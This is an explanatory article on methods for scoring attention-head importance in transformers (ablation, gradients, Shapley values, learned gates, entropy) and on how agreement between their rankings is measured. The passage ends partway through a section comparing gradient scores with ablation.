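# Do different methods agree on which attention heads matter?

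## How do the different methods rank attention heads?

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that revise them. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. A model has dozens to thousands of them. Some researchers want to know which heads matter so they can delete the rest (called pruning) and get a smaller, faster model. Others want to find where in the network a particular ability is located. Both groups give each head an importance score and rank the heads by it.

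Different methods of computing a head's importance score don't necessarily rank the same heads highest. To check whether two methods agree, researchers correlate their full rankings, count the heads that both place near the top, or prune the same model by each ranking and compare the resulting models. The scores measure quite different things, which affects how to interpret any of these comparisons.

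### An attention head and its multiplier

For each token *i*, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, each by multiplying the token's numbers by a matrix that the model learned in training. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, write this as

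αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)

The head's output at token *i* is the weighted sum of the values, oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. If one token has a weight of 0.9, the output is mostly that token's value.

Much of the work on head importance uses BERT, a language model from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The smaller one, BERT-base, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. It represents each token by 768 numbers, split evenly across the 12 heads in a layer, with 64 per head.

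Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's output by a number gₕ, so that a layer's attention output becomes Σₕ gₕ·Attₕ(x). Setting every multiplier to 1 leaves the trained model unchanged, and setting one to 0 removes that head, which is called zero ablation. One can instead replace the head's output with its average over many inputs (mean ablation) or with its output on some other input (resample ablation), and the head's score may depend on this choice. Michel and colleagues allow only 0 and 1, whereas Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, let the multiplier take any value in between. Either way, the performance of BERT-base becomes a function of 144 multipliers. Ablation, gradients, Shapley values and learned gates are four ways to reduce that function to one number per head.

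An invented model with four heads makes the differences easy to see. Its multipliers are a, b, c and d, and its performance, in points on some test, is

P = 10(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)) + 4c − 2d

Heads A and B are duplicates in their effect, though their attention patterns may differ. Either one adds 10 points to the model's score, and having both adds no more. Head C adds 4 points whatever the other heads do, and head D lowers the score by 2. The complete model scores 12 and a model with no heads scores 0. Removing only D gives the highest possible score, 14.

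### Scores that start from the complete model

Single-head ablation is the most direct score. Remove one head, leave all the others and all the weights alone, and record the drop:

ablation score of h = P(all heads) − P(all heads except h)

The score can be negative because removing a head sometimes improves performance. Scoring every head takes one evaluation per head plus one for the intact model, or 145 for BERT-base. In the example, A and B score 0, C scores 4 and D scores −2.

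When removing a head hardly changes performance, Michel and colleagues call the head "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because a head's score depends on which other heads are present. If heads A and B can compensate for each other, each scores 0 when removed alone, even though removing both lowers performance by 10 points.

The gradient score replaces removal with a nudge. It is the average absolute derivative of the loss (the error that training minimises) with respect to the multiplier, taken with all multipliers at 1:

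Iₕ = average over examples x of |∂L(x)/∂gₕ|

By the chain rule, this equals the average of |Attₕ(x)ᵀ ∂L(x)/∂Attₕ(x)|, where Attₕ(x) is the head's output and the derivative is the sensitivity of the loss to that output. One forward and one backward pass over the data therefore give the scores for all 144 heads, which is why the method is so popular. Li and colleagues say it requires one extra pass through the training data.

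We take the loss of the invented model to be −P. The derivatives of P with respect to the four multipliers are 10(1 − b), 10(1 − a), 4 and −2. With all heads present, these are 0, 0, 4 and −2, the same as the ablation scores. They match because performance in this example is linear in each multiplier when the others are fixed. In a real network, the slope at 1 need not predict the effect of reducing a multiplier to 0. Taking the absolute value changes the scores to 0, 0, 4 and 2, which moves the harmful head D ahead of the duplicates.

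Michel and colleagues report that taking the absolute value is crucial, since otherwise examples with large positive and large negative derivatives cancel. But because they take it for each example before averaging, a head can score high even when its effects cancel on average. If a head's derivative is +3 on half of the examples and −3 on the other half, its gradient score is 3, but its ablation score is about 0 if the loss is roughly linear in the head's multiplier. Heads like this would make the two rankings differ even in a model without any duplicates.

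A gradient method can keep the sign of the derivative. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025), a paper on models that take images as well as text, describes both signed and unsigned versions. A negative derivative of the loss marks a supportive head, since amplifying it would lower the loss, and a positive one marks a potentially harmful head. The derivative for head D is +2, so a signed version would rank D last, as ablation does.

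Michel and colleagues also divide the scores in each layer by their ℓ2 norm. This keeps the order within a layer but can move a head from layer 3 above a head from layer 9. Two studies that both report "gradient importance" may therefore rank the same heads differently because only one of them normalised the scores.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) show in *Entropy Meets Importance* that masking several heads at once raises the loss by at most the sum of their gradient scores plus a second term, which grows with the curvature of the loss and with the squared size of the masked outputs. They argue that the first term normally dominates, and if so, it is sensible to remove the heads with the smallest gradient scores. The first term does not dominate when heads are duplicates. For A and B it is zero, so the second term must cover the entire loss of 10 points, and a ranking by gradient score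 ignores that term.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. The players here are heads. Start with none of them, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much performance rises when head h arrives. The head Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

φₕ = (1/N!) × Σ over orders of [P(heads before h, and h) − P(heads before h)]

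A adds 10 points in the half of all orders where it arrives before B and nothing in the rest, so its value is 5. B's value is also 5, by the same reasoning. C always adds 4 and D always subtracts 2, so their values are 4 and −2. The four values sum to 12, the difference between the complete model and the empty one, and the values always sum to this difference. This method ranks the duplicates A and B first, whereas ablation ranked them behind C.

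Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied Shapley values to attention heads to find those that hurt a multilingual model in particular languages. They preferred Shapley values to gradients for two reasons. First, the sign of a Shapley value shows whether a head helps or hurts, while the loss is sensitive to the removal of both kinds of head. Second, Shapley values can be computed from accuracy, while gradient methods must use the loss because accuracy has no useful derivative. Gradient and Shapley rankings of the same model therefore often summarise different measures of performance. Ablation shares both advantages over gradients.

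An exact calculation requires an evaluation for every subset of heads, which for 144 heads means 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, evaluations. Held and Yang instead sample random orderings of the heads. Even with two shortcuts, this takes 3.27 × 10^16 arithmetic operations by their count, about a hundred times the 3.33 × 10^14 needed for gradient scores. It took several days on one graphics processor, with only 512 examples per language.

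Shortcuts for estimating Shapley values can change the ranking. Held and Yang deliberately stop removing heads in each random order once fewer than half remain, so that the estimate gives more weight to each head's effect when most of the network is present. In the four-head example, we could similarly remove heads in random order, stop after two, and average each head's effect over the orders in which it was removed. The loss from removing A is 0 if A goes first, and 10 if A goes second and B went first, which happens in one third of the orders where A goes second. A and B therefore average about 1.7 each, while C still scores 4. This puts the duplicates back below C, so the truncated Shapley ranking matches the ablation ranking. Measured agreement between "Shapley values" and ablation may therefore be partly due to the truncation.

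The other shortcut is to take more samples where they are most needed. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) devised it for single neurons in *Neuron Shapley*. They wanted to find the top k, so they keep sampling only the neurons whose place inside or outside the top k is still uncertain. Held and Yang wanted to find the harmful heads, so they stop sampling a head once they are confident that its value is above zero. This gives reliable signs, but the order among the clearly helpful heads, which most people would call the ranking, is based on less data.

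### Learned gates

Training can also choose the heads. Turn each multiplier into a gate with a trainable setting, charge a price for every open gate, and let gradient descent find the best compromise between performance and price. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, would have liked to charge for the number of non-zero gates, but a count moves in jumps and has no useful derivative. They made each gate random instead, drawing it from a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that gives exactly 0 and exactly 1 positive probability, and charged for the probability that the gate is not zero:

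training objective = loss + λ × Σₕ (1 − P(gₕ = 0))

The coefficient λ is the penalty for each open head. Suppose it is 3 points in the four-head example. Opening C gains 4 points, which exceeds the penalty, so its gate opens. Opening D loses 2 points even before the penalty, so its gate closes. A and B are duplicates, so the net gain from opening A depends on b, the probability that B's gate is open. This gain is 10(1 − b) − 3, which is −3 if B is fully open and +7 if B is closed. If A and B both start fully open, their probabilities fall together to 0.7, where the net gain is zero. The slightest imbalance then sends one up to 1 and the other down to 0, so the method keeps C and one of the two duplicates, chosen by chance.

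The gates thus put two identical heads at opposite ends of the scale, which none of the other scores would do. A closed gate can also mean either that a head is redundant, like the duplicate, or that it is harmful, like D, since both finish at 0. The output is closer to a set than to a ranking, because Voita and colleagues found that their gates finished either almost fully open or almost fully closed. One can recover an order by raising the penalty λ and watching which heads survive, but Li and colleagues found this awkward on BERT-base. The number of surviving heads did not fall steadily as λ rose, going from 30 to 11 between λ = 0.0009 and λ = 0.0014, and no value of λ kept more than 117 of the 144 heads. Likewise, no penalty yields a three-head version of the four-head model, because any positive penalty removes one duplicate as well as D.

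Versions of the method differ in whether the model's weights stay fixed. Voita and colleagues started from a finished translation model and continued training its encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) together with the gates. The surviving heads could then take over work from those that were closing, so the gates describe a model that has adapted to losing heads. Li and colleagues call this joint pruning and contrast it with pipelined pruning, which leaves the finished weights unchanged. Joint pruning needs no training beyond the usual fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' own gates fix the number of surviving heads in advance, and the pipelined version of these gates needs one more pass through the data.

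*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) also freezes the weights. It addresses the ambiguity of a closed gate by fitting the gates of a Llama 3 model twice, once with a weak push towards 1 and once with a weak push towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open both times, interfering if its gate stays shut both times, and irrelevant if its gate follows the push. Each head has only one trainable number, so the fit takes minutes. Of the four heads, C would be classed as facilitating, D as interfering, one duplicate as facilitating and the other as irrelevant. A new random seed could swap the duplicates' labels.

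Similar swapping occurs in real models. Nam and colleagues repeated the fit with ten seeds. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a syntax task, 72.8% of heads counted as facilitating under at least one seed, but only 0.7% did under all ten. They infer that the model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, so a head's role depends on which others are active. Noise in the fitting could also cause some of this variation. On mathematical problems, however, 18.3% of the same model's heads counted as facilitating under every seed, so the procedure can give stable results when a task requires more of the network.

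### Attention entropy and confidence

The remaining scores leave the multipliers alone and look only at the attention weights. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads them:

Hₕ = average over sentences and tokens i of −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ

The entropy of a head's attention is 0 when the head puts all its weight on one token and log n when it spreads the weight evenly over n tokens. Clark and colleagues measured an entropy of 3.89 (in natural-log units) in BERT-base's last layer for attention from the special token that opens every input. An even spread over about 49 tokens would have the same entropy, and the passages were at most 128 tokens long.

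Longer texts allow higher entropy, so some studies divide it by log n to get a number between 0 and 1. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, points out that the result also depends on whether entropy is computed before or after averaging over inputs. If a head puts all its weight on one position for one input and on a different position for the next, its entropy is 0 both times. Averaging the two attention patterns first gives an entropy of log 2, which makes the head look less focused than it is.

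To turn entropy into an importance score one has to decide which end of the scale is good. The usual assumption, in Guo and Sheridan (2026), *Greedy-Gnorm*, as well as in Choi and colleagues, is that a focused head is an important head, so low entropy ranks high. Voita and colleagues had the same intuition about confidence, which is simpler to compute:

confidence of h = average over tokens i of the largest weight αᵢⱼ

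Entropy and confidence can rank heads differently even though they are closely related. Over four tokens, a head with weights 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 has entropy 0.69 and confidence 0.5. A head that puts 0.6 on one token and splits the remaining 0.4 equally among the other three has entropy 1.11 and confidence 0.6. The first head ranks higher by entropy, where lower values rank higher, and the second ranks higher by confidence.

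Both scores need only a forward pass over some text, without labels or a loss. They therefore can't distinguish a head that focuses on something useful from one whose focus has little effect. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in BERT-base's layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing this attention barely affects the loss. They suspect that heads attend to this token when their usual function doesn't apply. A head that does this would have low entropy. Voita and colleagues exclude the end-of-sentence symbol from their confidence score because it is not a real token, but the plain entropy formula has no such correction.

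A focused head can also matter little. Choi and colleagues point out that the gradient score depends on a head's output and the gradient at that output, and that a focused head and a diffuse one can produce similar outputs. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports two heads in the model's first layer that were about equally focused, with normalised entropies between 0.22 and 0.24. Removing one had almost no effect, while removing the other had the largest effect in the experiment. The paper concludes that focus is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. This pair supports the claim that focus is not sufficient, but testing whether it is necessary would require looking at diffuse heads.

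In the four-head model, the performance function does not constrain the heads' entropies, so a ranking by entropy could put A, B, C and D in any order.

| Score | State of the other heads | Signed? | Cost for N heads | A, B, C, D in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation | all present | yes | N + 1 evaluations | 0, 0, 4, −2 |
| Gradient score | all present | usually not | one forward and backward pass over the data | 0, 0, 4, 2 |
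| Head Shapley value | every possible subset | yes | 2^N evaluations if exact; by sampling, about 100 times the gradient cost | 5, 5, 4, −2 |
| Learned gate | adjusting at the same time | no | a training run | 1, 0, 1, 0 or 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Attention entropy, confidence | all present, nothing altered | no | one forward pass over the data | any order |

### Pruning the four heads

Pruning by a ranking means removing heads from the bottom up. A static ranking is one that the researcher computes once, on the complete model, and then follows to the end. A recomputed ranking gets fresh scores after each removal. Here is what remains of the invented model, with its performance, under each policy:

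| Ranking | Three heads left | Two heads left | One head left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, static | A, B, C: 14 | C and a duplicate: 14 | C: 4 |
| Gradient score, static | a duplicate, C, D: 12 | C, D: 2 | C: 4 |
| Gradient score, recomputed | a duplicate, C, D: 12 | C and a duplicate: 14 | a duplicate: 10 |
| Shapley value, static or recomputed | A, B, C: 14 | A, B: 10 | a duplicate: 10 |
| Learned gates | no price gives three | C and a duplicate: 14 | a duplicate: 10 |

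With two heads left, the ablation ranking beats the Shapley ranking by 14 to 10, but with one head left, it loses by 4 to 10. An experimenter who tested only one pruning level could find either ranking clearly better, depending on the level.

One fixed order is best however many heads are kept: one duplicate, then C, then the other duplicate, then D. No score that treats identical heads identically can produce this order, because it must place the duplicates next to each other, either both above C or both below. Ablation ranks them below C and so keeps the wrong head when one is left, while the Shapley value ranks them above C and keeps the wrong pair when two are left. Gates avoid this problem by treating the duplicates differently.

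The static gradient ranking does worst. A and B both score 0, so they are removed first, and the job worth 10 points is lost. Recomputing the scores once, after removing A, would have prevented this, because the derivative for B becomes 10(1 − 0) = 10 and B moves from the bottom of the list to the top. Recomputing doesn't always help, however. After D is removed, the recomputed Shapley values for A, B and C are still 5, 5 and 4, so C is still removed next.

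Guo and Sheridan removed single heads from BERT and found that the gradients changed in other layers as well as in the layer that had lost the head. The inputs to a gradient-based score therefore change when a head is removed, but Guo and Sheridan did not report how often the ranking of the heads changed. Their pruning method recomputes a gradient-based score after every removal, and it prunes better than a ranking by attention entropy that they computed only once. We cannot tell whether the updating caused this advantage, because the two methods also use different scores and the comparison did not include a gradient-based score computed only once.

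Recomputing the scores takes more computation. For BERT-base, pruning all the heads one at a time with recomputed gradients takes 144 rounds of forward and backward passes, compared with one for a static ranking, and recomputed ablation takes over 10,000 evaluations. Many studies compromise by updating the scores after each batch of removals, but their descriptions do not always make clear whether and when the scores were updated. Michel and colleagues, whose pruning experiments are the usual baseline in this literature, write that they sorted all the heads by score and then removed 10% at each step. Held and Yang describe this as a static ranking, as do Guo and Sheridan, but Li and colleagues write that the scores are recomputed each time a certain number of heads has been removed. In the four-head model, with two heads left, the choice between static and recomputed scores makes a difference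 of 12 points out of 14.

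## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

Two rankings can agree over the whole list but disagree near the top, or the reverse. Noise, ties and how the scores were prepared affect measured agreement both overall and near the top. No measure of agreement shows whether either ranking is correct.

### Correlations over the whole list

Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to ranks instead of scores, as *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) explains. If there are no ties among the N heads, and dₕ is the difference between head h's two ranks, it simplifies to

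ρ = 1 − 6 Σₕ dₕ² / (N(N² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. Using ranks limits the influence of extreme scores. If removing one head does far more damage than removing any other, a correlation of the raw scores depends heavily on that head. With ranks, the gap between first and second place counts the same as the gap between 100th and 101st.

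Kendall's tau counts pairs of heads. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same head of the two first, and discordant if they disagree:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (N(N − 1)/2)

BERT-base's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. A tau of 0.5 means that the rankings order 75% of the pairs the same way.

Spearman correlation squares the differences in rank, so it is more sensitive than tau to a few heads that move a long way. If the top head falls to rank 101 and the 100 heads below it each move up one place, 100 pairs reverse order and both measures are 0.98. If ranks 1–10 instead swap places with ranks 11–20, 100 pairs also reverse order and tau is still 0.98, but no head moves more than ten places, so the Spearman correlation is 0.996.

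### Agreement at the top

Someone looking for the heads behind a particular ability usually wants a short list. Top-k overlap is the number of heads that both rankings place among their first k. The Jaccard index divides this number by the size of the two lists combined:

J = overlap / (2k − overlap)

The Jaccard index is lower than the share of heads in common, which can mislead readers who are used to percentages. Two top-ten lists that share five heads have a Jaccard index of 0.33, and lists that share eight have an index of 0.67. Both measures ignore order within the lists, and they treat a head that drops from 10th to 11th place the same as one that drops to 144th.

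Rank-biased overlap avoids a fixed cut-off. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed it for lists such as search results, where the first few entries matter most. It takes the share of heads in common at every depth d, from the first head alone to the whole list, and averages these shares with weights that shrink as d grows. If A_d is the top-d overlap divided by d, the formula in Corsi and Urbano (2024), *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, is

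RBO = ((1 − p)/p) × Σ_d A_d × p^d

The persistence p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. At p = 0.9, depths 1 to 10 carry 65% of the total weight. A higher p spreads the weight further down the list, so two rank-biased overlap values are comparable only if they were computed with the same p.

### How the measures can disagree

Two altered versions of a 144-head ranking show how much agreement across the whole list can differ from agreement among the top heads. The swapped version exchanges ranks 1–10 with ranks 11–20 and leaves the rest unchanged. The shuffled version keeps the top ten in place and puts the other 134 heads in random order. The table compares each version with the original ranking, and the last column gives the average for two unrelated rankings.

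| Measure | Swapped | Shuffled (average) | Unrelated (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.996 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Top-10 overlap | 0 heads | 10 heads | 0.7 heads |
| Jaccard index, top 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

In the swapped version, 20 heads each move ten places, so the squared differences in rank sum to 2,000. The Spearman correlation is 1 minus 6 × 2,000 / 2,985,840, or about 0.996. In the shuffled version, randomly ordering m heads gives an average sum of m(m² − 1)/6, which is 400,995 for 134 heads and lowers the correlation to 0.19. The correlation stays above zero because the top ten heads, which are far from the middle of the list, still agree.

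The choice of k can also matter a lot. The swapped version has no top-10 overlap with the original, but its top-20 overlap is perfect. A single k may make agreement look unusually high or low, so it is safer to report several.

Real scores can also agree well across a whole ranking but poorly at the top. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares two scores that rank pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, by how strongly the earlier head's output feeds into the later head. Across all pairs, the Spearman correlation between the two scores was 0.84 to 0.89, depending on the type of connection. Among pairs in the top 3% by either score, it was between −0.25 and 0.19.

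Part of that fall comes from how Yamagiwa and colleagues chose the subset. A pair with a low value on one score can enter the subset only if it has a high value on the other. This selection lowers the correlation even when the scores agree fairly well. Top-k overlap doesn't have this problem, so it is the better measure of agreement at the top.

### Overlap by chance

Two unrelated rankings will share some top heads by chance. If one top-ten list is fixed and the other is drawn at random from 144 heads, each head on the fixed list has a 10/144 chance of appearing on the other, so the expected overlap is 10 × 10/144, or about 0.7 heads. For lists of k heads out of N, the expected overlap is k²/N heads, or a fraction k/N of the list. This matters for pruning, where the lists are long. If two methods each discard 58 of the 144 heads, they will agree on about 23 of those 58, or 40%, even if their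 rankings are unrelated.

The hypergeometric test gives the probability of a particular overlap. If the second list is a random draw of k heads from N, the chance that it shares exactly m heads with the first is

P(m) = C(k, m) × C(N − k, k − m) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two top-ten lists from 144 heads, the chance of no overlap is 48% and the chance of exactly one shared head is 38%. Three or more shared heads occur by luck about 2.3% of the time, and four or more about 0.2% of the time.

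An overlap of three heads would therefore pass the usual 5% threshold, although the two methods disagree about seven of their ten heads. A small p-value is evidence that the rankings are related, but the overlap measures how closely. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) reports the Jaccard index, the Spearman correlation and an exact hypergeometric test together, so a reader can check both the strength of the agreement and its statistical significance.

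The test also assumes that every head is equally likely to reach the top, but importance scores often favour certain layers. If two methods drew their top ten at random from the 36 heads in the same three layers of BERT-base, they would share 100/36, or about 2.8, heads on average. This overlap would often be significant under the test, even though the methods agreed only about the layers. Drawing random lists with the same number of heads from each layer as the real ones would separate agreement about layers from agreement about heads within them.

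Chance overlap is also high when there are few candidates. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked for circuits, small sets of a model's components that are enough to preserve its answers on a task. They ran their search twice on the same models and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The Jaccard index was 0.78 to 0.80, but for one of the models, random draws from the candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77. Rank-biased overlap, which also depends on the order, was 0.86 to 0.88, far above its chance level of about 0.4.

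### How noise limits agreement

A method estimates importance scores from a finite set of examples, so it may rank the heads differently on new ones. Its reliability is the degree to which it reproduces its own ranking. Psychologists have the same problem when they rank people by test scores. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) note that the reliability of two measures limits their observed correlation. They also point out that, with the same measurement error, a measure is less reliable if the true values of the ranked items are close together.

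Attention heads often have similar importance scores. Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 heads in a translation model's encoder, one at a time, and found a statistically significant change in translation quality for only eight. The order of the other 88 could be largely noise. The researchers also repeated single-head ablation on a second dataset, for both this model and BERT, and report a correlation above 0.5 between the heads' effects on the two datasets. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the datasets, because they chose the second from a different domain, where some heads may matter more. But the result suggests that ablation scores may be only moderately reproducible.

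Random error lowers correlations in a predictable way. If the errors of two methods are independent, they leave the covariance of the scores unchanged on average but increase the variance of each score. The correlation divides the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances, so it falls:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of method 1 × reliability of method 2)

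The formula applies to correlations between scores and is only approximate for ranks. If ablation had a reliability of 0.5, gradient scores had a reliability of 0.9, and the true correlation between them were 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.8 × √0.45, or 0.54. Even if the two methods measured the same thing, the observed correlation would be only about 0.67. Comparing 0.54 with 1 would therefore make the methods seem to disagree much more than they do.

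Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) traces this correction to Charles Spearman in 1904 and notes that the result can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. The correction is very unstable when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation, based on psychological tests, in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Reporting the reliabilities next to the uncorrected correlation is more informative.

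Noise can also make agreement look too high. If a researcher computes both scores on the same few hundred examples, any peculiarity of those examples can affect both rankings, so their errors are no longer independent. Computing each score on a different half of the data avoids this. Top-k overlap has no equally simple formula, but a method's overlap with itself on fresh data provides a comparison. If two runs of ablation on different examples share only six of their top ten heads, an overlap of five between ablation and gradients is close to the most one could expect.

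### Ties

Many scores give several heads the same value. Accuracy on 1,000 examples can only change in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so heads tie if removing them changes the number of correct answers by the same amount. In Michel and colleagues' table for the translation encoder, which rounds to two decimals, nine of the 96 heads score 0.03. Learned gates that finish either open or closed produce two large groups of tied heads.

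Sorting software often orders tied heads by head number, which can inflate the overlap between two rankings. Suppose two methods both give the same 30 heads the top score. If the software orders them by number, both top-ten lists contain the same ten heads. If it orders them at random, separately for each method, the expected overlap is 10 × 10/30, or about 3.3 heads, even though the scores are the same. Corsi and Urbano describe this effect in search results, where breaking ties by document number inflates rank-biased overlap because tied documents appear in the same order in both lists.

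Sheng and Fu's comparison of two models is an example of how ties distort overlap. They trained transformers with 8 layers, 128 heads per layer and about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. One was an ordinary dense model, and another was trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero. After training them further with reinforcement learning, Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from both models, scored each head by the number of circuit connections that run through it, and compared the two top-ten lists. This measures overlap for one method on two models rather than two methods on one model, but ties distort both kinds of comparison in the same way.

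The Jaccard index was 0.666 on examples that both models solved and 0.554 on near misses, which corresponds to roughly eight and seven shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal connection counts, and the procedure had broken these ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, without changing the circuits or the scores, the Jaccard index fell to 0.028 and 0.027, which corresponds to about half a shared head out of ten.

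Comparing the original figures with chance did not reveal the effect of tie-breaking. Sheng and Fu drew random lists from the 31 heads that appeared in the top tens for solved examples. These lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.199, so the observed 0.666 was highly significant (p < 0.001). But both observed lists broke ties by head number, which can raise overlap above chance and has nothing to do with importance. The same rule also gave a Jaccard index of about 0.95 between the sparsest models (90% of weights at zero) trained from different random seeds. This figure probably reflects the numbering too, because there is no obvious reason why heads with the same number in two such models should do the same job. Sheng and Fu did not report this comparison with random tie-breaking.

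A low overlap after random tie-breaking does not prove that the important heads differ. In the 30-head example, two rankings of identical scores shared only a third of their top ten. Sheng and Fu therefore also ranked heads with a gradient-based score that had no ties at the cut-off, using models from a different training seed. The mean Jaccard index over nine tasks was 0.00585, equivalent to one shared head in one task, compared with 0.00534 expected by chance. Ranking heads by the measured effect of mean ablation also gave 0.00585, as did activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from another run of the model. So the dense and sparse models probably do rely on different heads, and the original overlap was misleading.

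Correlations over the whole list have standard ways to handle ties. Spearman correlation usually gives tied heads the average of the ranks they occupy. Kendall's tau has two versions for ties. One averages over all possible orders of the tied items and suits comparisons with a trusted reference ranking. The other adjusts for the information lost through ties, so that two identical lists still score 1. Corsi and Urbano extend both versions to rank-biased overlap. For top-k overlap, a study can report how many heads tie at the cut-off and average the overlap over many random tie-breaks.

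### Absolute values and layer-wise normalisation

Some disagreement between rankings comes from whether the scores keep their sign. In the four-head model, the signed gradient scores match the ablation scores, so the Spearman correlation is 1. Taking absolute values of the gradient scores moves the harmful head D up to second place and lowers the correlation to 0.33, although both methods still use the same information about the model.

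Taking the absolute value of the ablation scores as well would restore the correlation to 1 in this example, but not always in a real model, because the gradient score takes absolute values before averaging over examples, whereas an ablation score normally averages first. A fairer comparison would measure the change in loss on each example when the head is removed, then average the absolute values of those changes.

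Layer-wise normalisation can reorder heads just as much. Suppose two heads in one layer have gradient scores of 8 and 6, and two in another have 1.2 and 0.5. Dividing each layer's scores by their ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares, here 10 and 1.3) gives 0.8 and 0.6 in the first layer and 0.92 and 0.38 in the second. The head with a raw score of 1.2 moves from third to first, and the Spearman correlation between the raw and normalised rankings is only 0.4.

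The squares of the normalised scores in each layer sum to 1, so in BERT-base at least one of the 12 heads in every layer must score 0.29 or more, however little the layer matters. This tends to spread the top heads across layers. Ablation scores usually aren't normalised this way, so a normalised gradient ranking can differ from an ablation ranking even if the two methods agree perfectly within each layer. Averaging the Spearman correlations computed within each layer removes this effect but leaves out every comparison between heads in different layers.

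## How closely do gradient scores match the effect of removing a head?

Gradient scores are a substitute for removing every head in turn, which takes more compute. Researchers have compared the two methods by pruning the same model with each method's ranking, and by correlating estimated effects with measured ones. In the pruning tests, the gradient ranking usually works better than the ablation ranking it is supposed to approximate. The correlations are mostly for attribution patching, a close relative of the gradient score. In Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, attribution patching estimates agree almost perfectly with measured effects on the top heads, but only moderately over the whole list.

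### The gradient score as an estimate of zero ablation

Removing a head moves its multiplier g from 1 to 0. If L(g) is the loss with all other multipliers at 1, Taylor's theorem gives the change as

L(0) − L(1) = −L′(1) + ½L″(ξ)

for some ξ between 0 and 1. The first term is the slope of the loss at g = 1, with its sign reversed. The second term depends on curvature, which is how much the slope changes on the way to 0. The gradient score keeps the slope, drops the curvature and takes an absolute value. It is therefore a good estimate of the size of the effect when the loss is nearly a straight line in g.

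A straight-line estimate of the loss can be far off when the model is very confident. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is its margin in favour of the right one. Head E adds 6 to the margin on easy examples, raising it from 2 to 8. Removing E raises the loss on these examples by 0.127, but the slope predicts a rise of only 0.002 because the loss is almost flat at a margin of 8, a problem known as saturation. Head F adds 0.1 to the margin on hard examples, raising it from 0.4 to 0.5. Removing F raises the loss on these by 0.039, and the slope predicts 0.038. If both kinds of example are equally common, E's ablation score is about three times F's, but F's gradient score is nearly 19 times E's. If ablation were measured by accuracy instead, both heads would score 0, because the classifier still gets every example right after either head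 is removed.

Curvature can also make the gradient score too high. If the loss is (g − ½)², the slope at g = 1 is 1, but removing the head doesn't change the loss, which is ¼ at both g = 0 and g = 1.

A more general problem is that training pushes the average signed derivative toward zero for every head, useful or not. Multiplying a head's output by g is the same as multiplying its output weights by g, and training adjusts those weights until no small change lowers the average loss. In a fully trained model, the signed derivatives would therefore average to zero on the training data, and the whole average effect of removing a head would come from the curvature. Real models only approach this state, but it helps explain why Michel and colleagues found that taking the absolute value was crucial.

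The absolute value also causes some of the mismatch with ablation, because a head whose effects cancel across examples still gets a high gradient score.

### The first comparison on the same models

Michel and colleagues compared the two rankings by pruning heads from two trained models. One was BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was a six-layer English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence (in the encoder), within the translation, and from the translation to the source. They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

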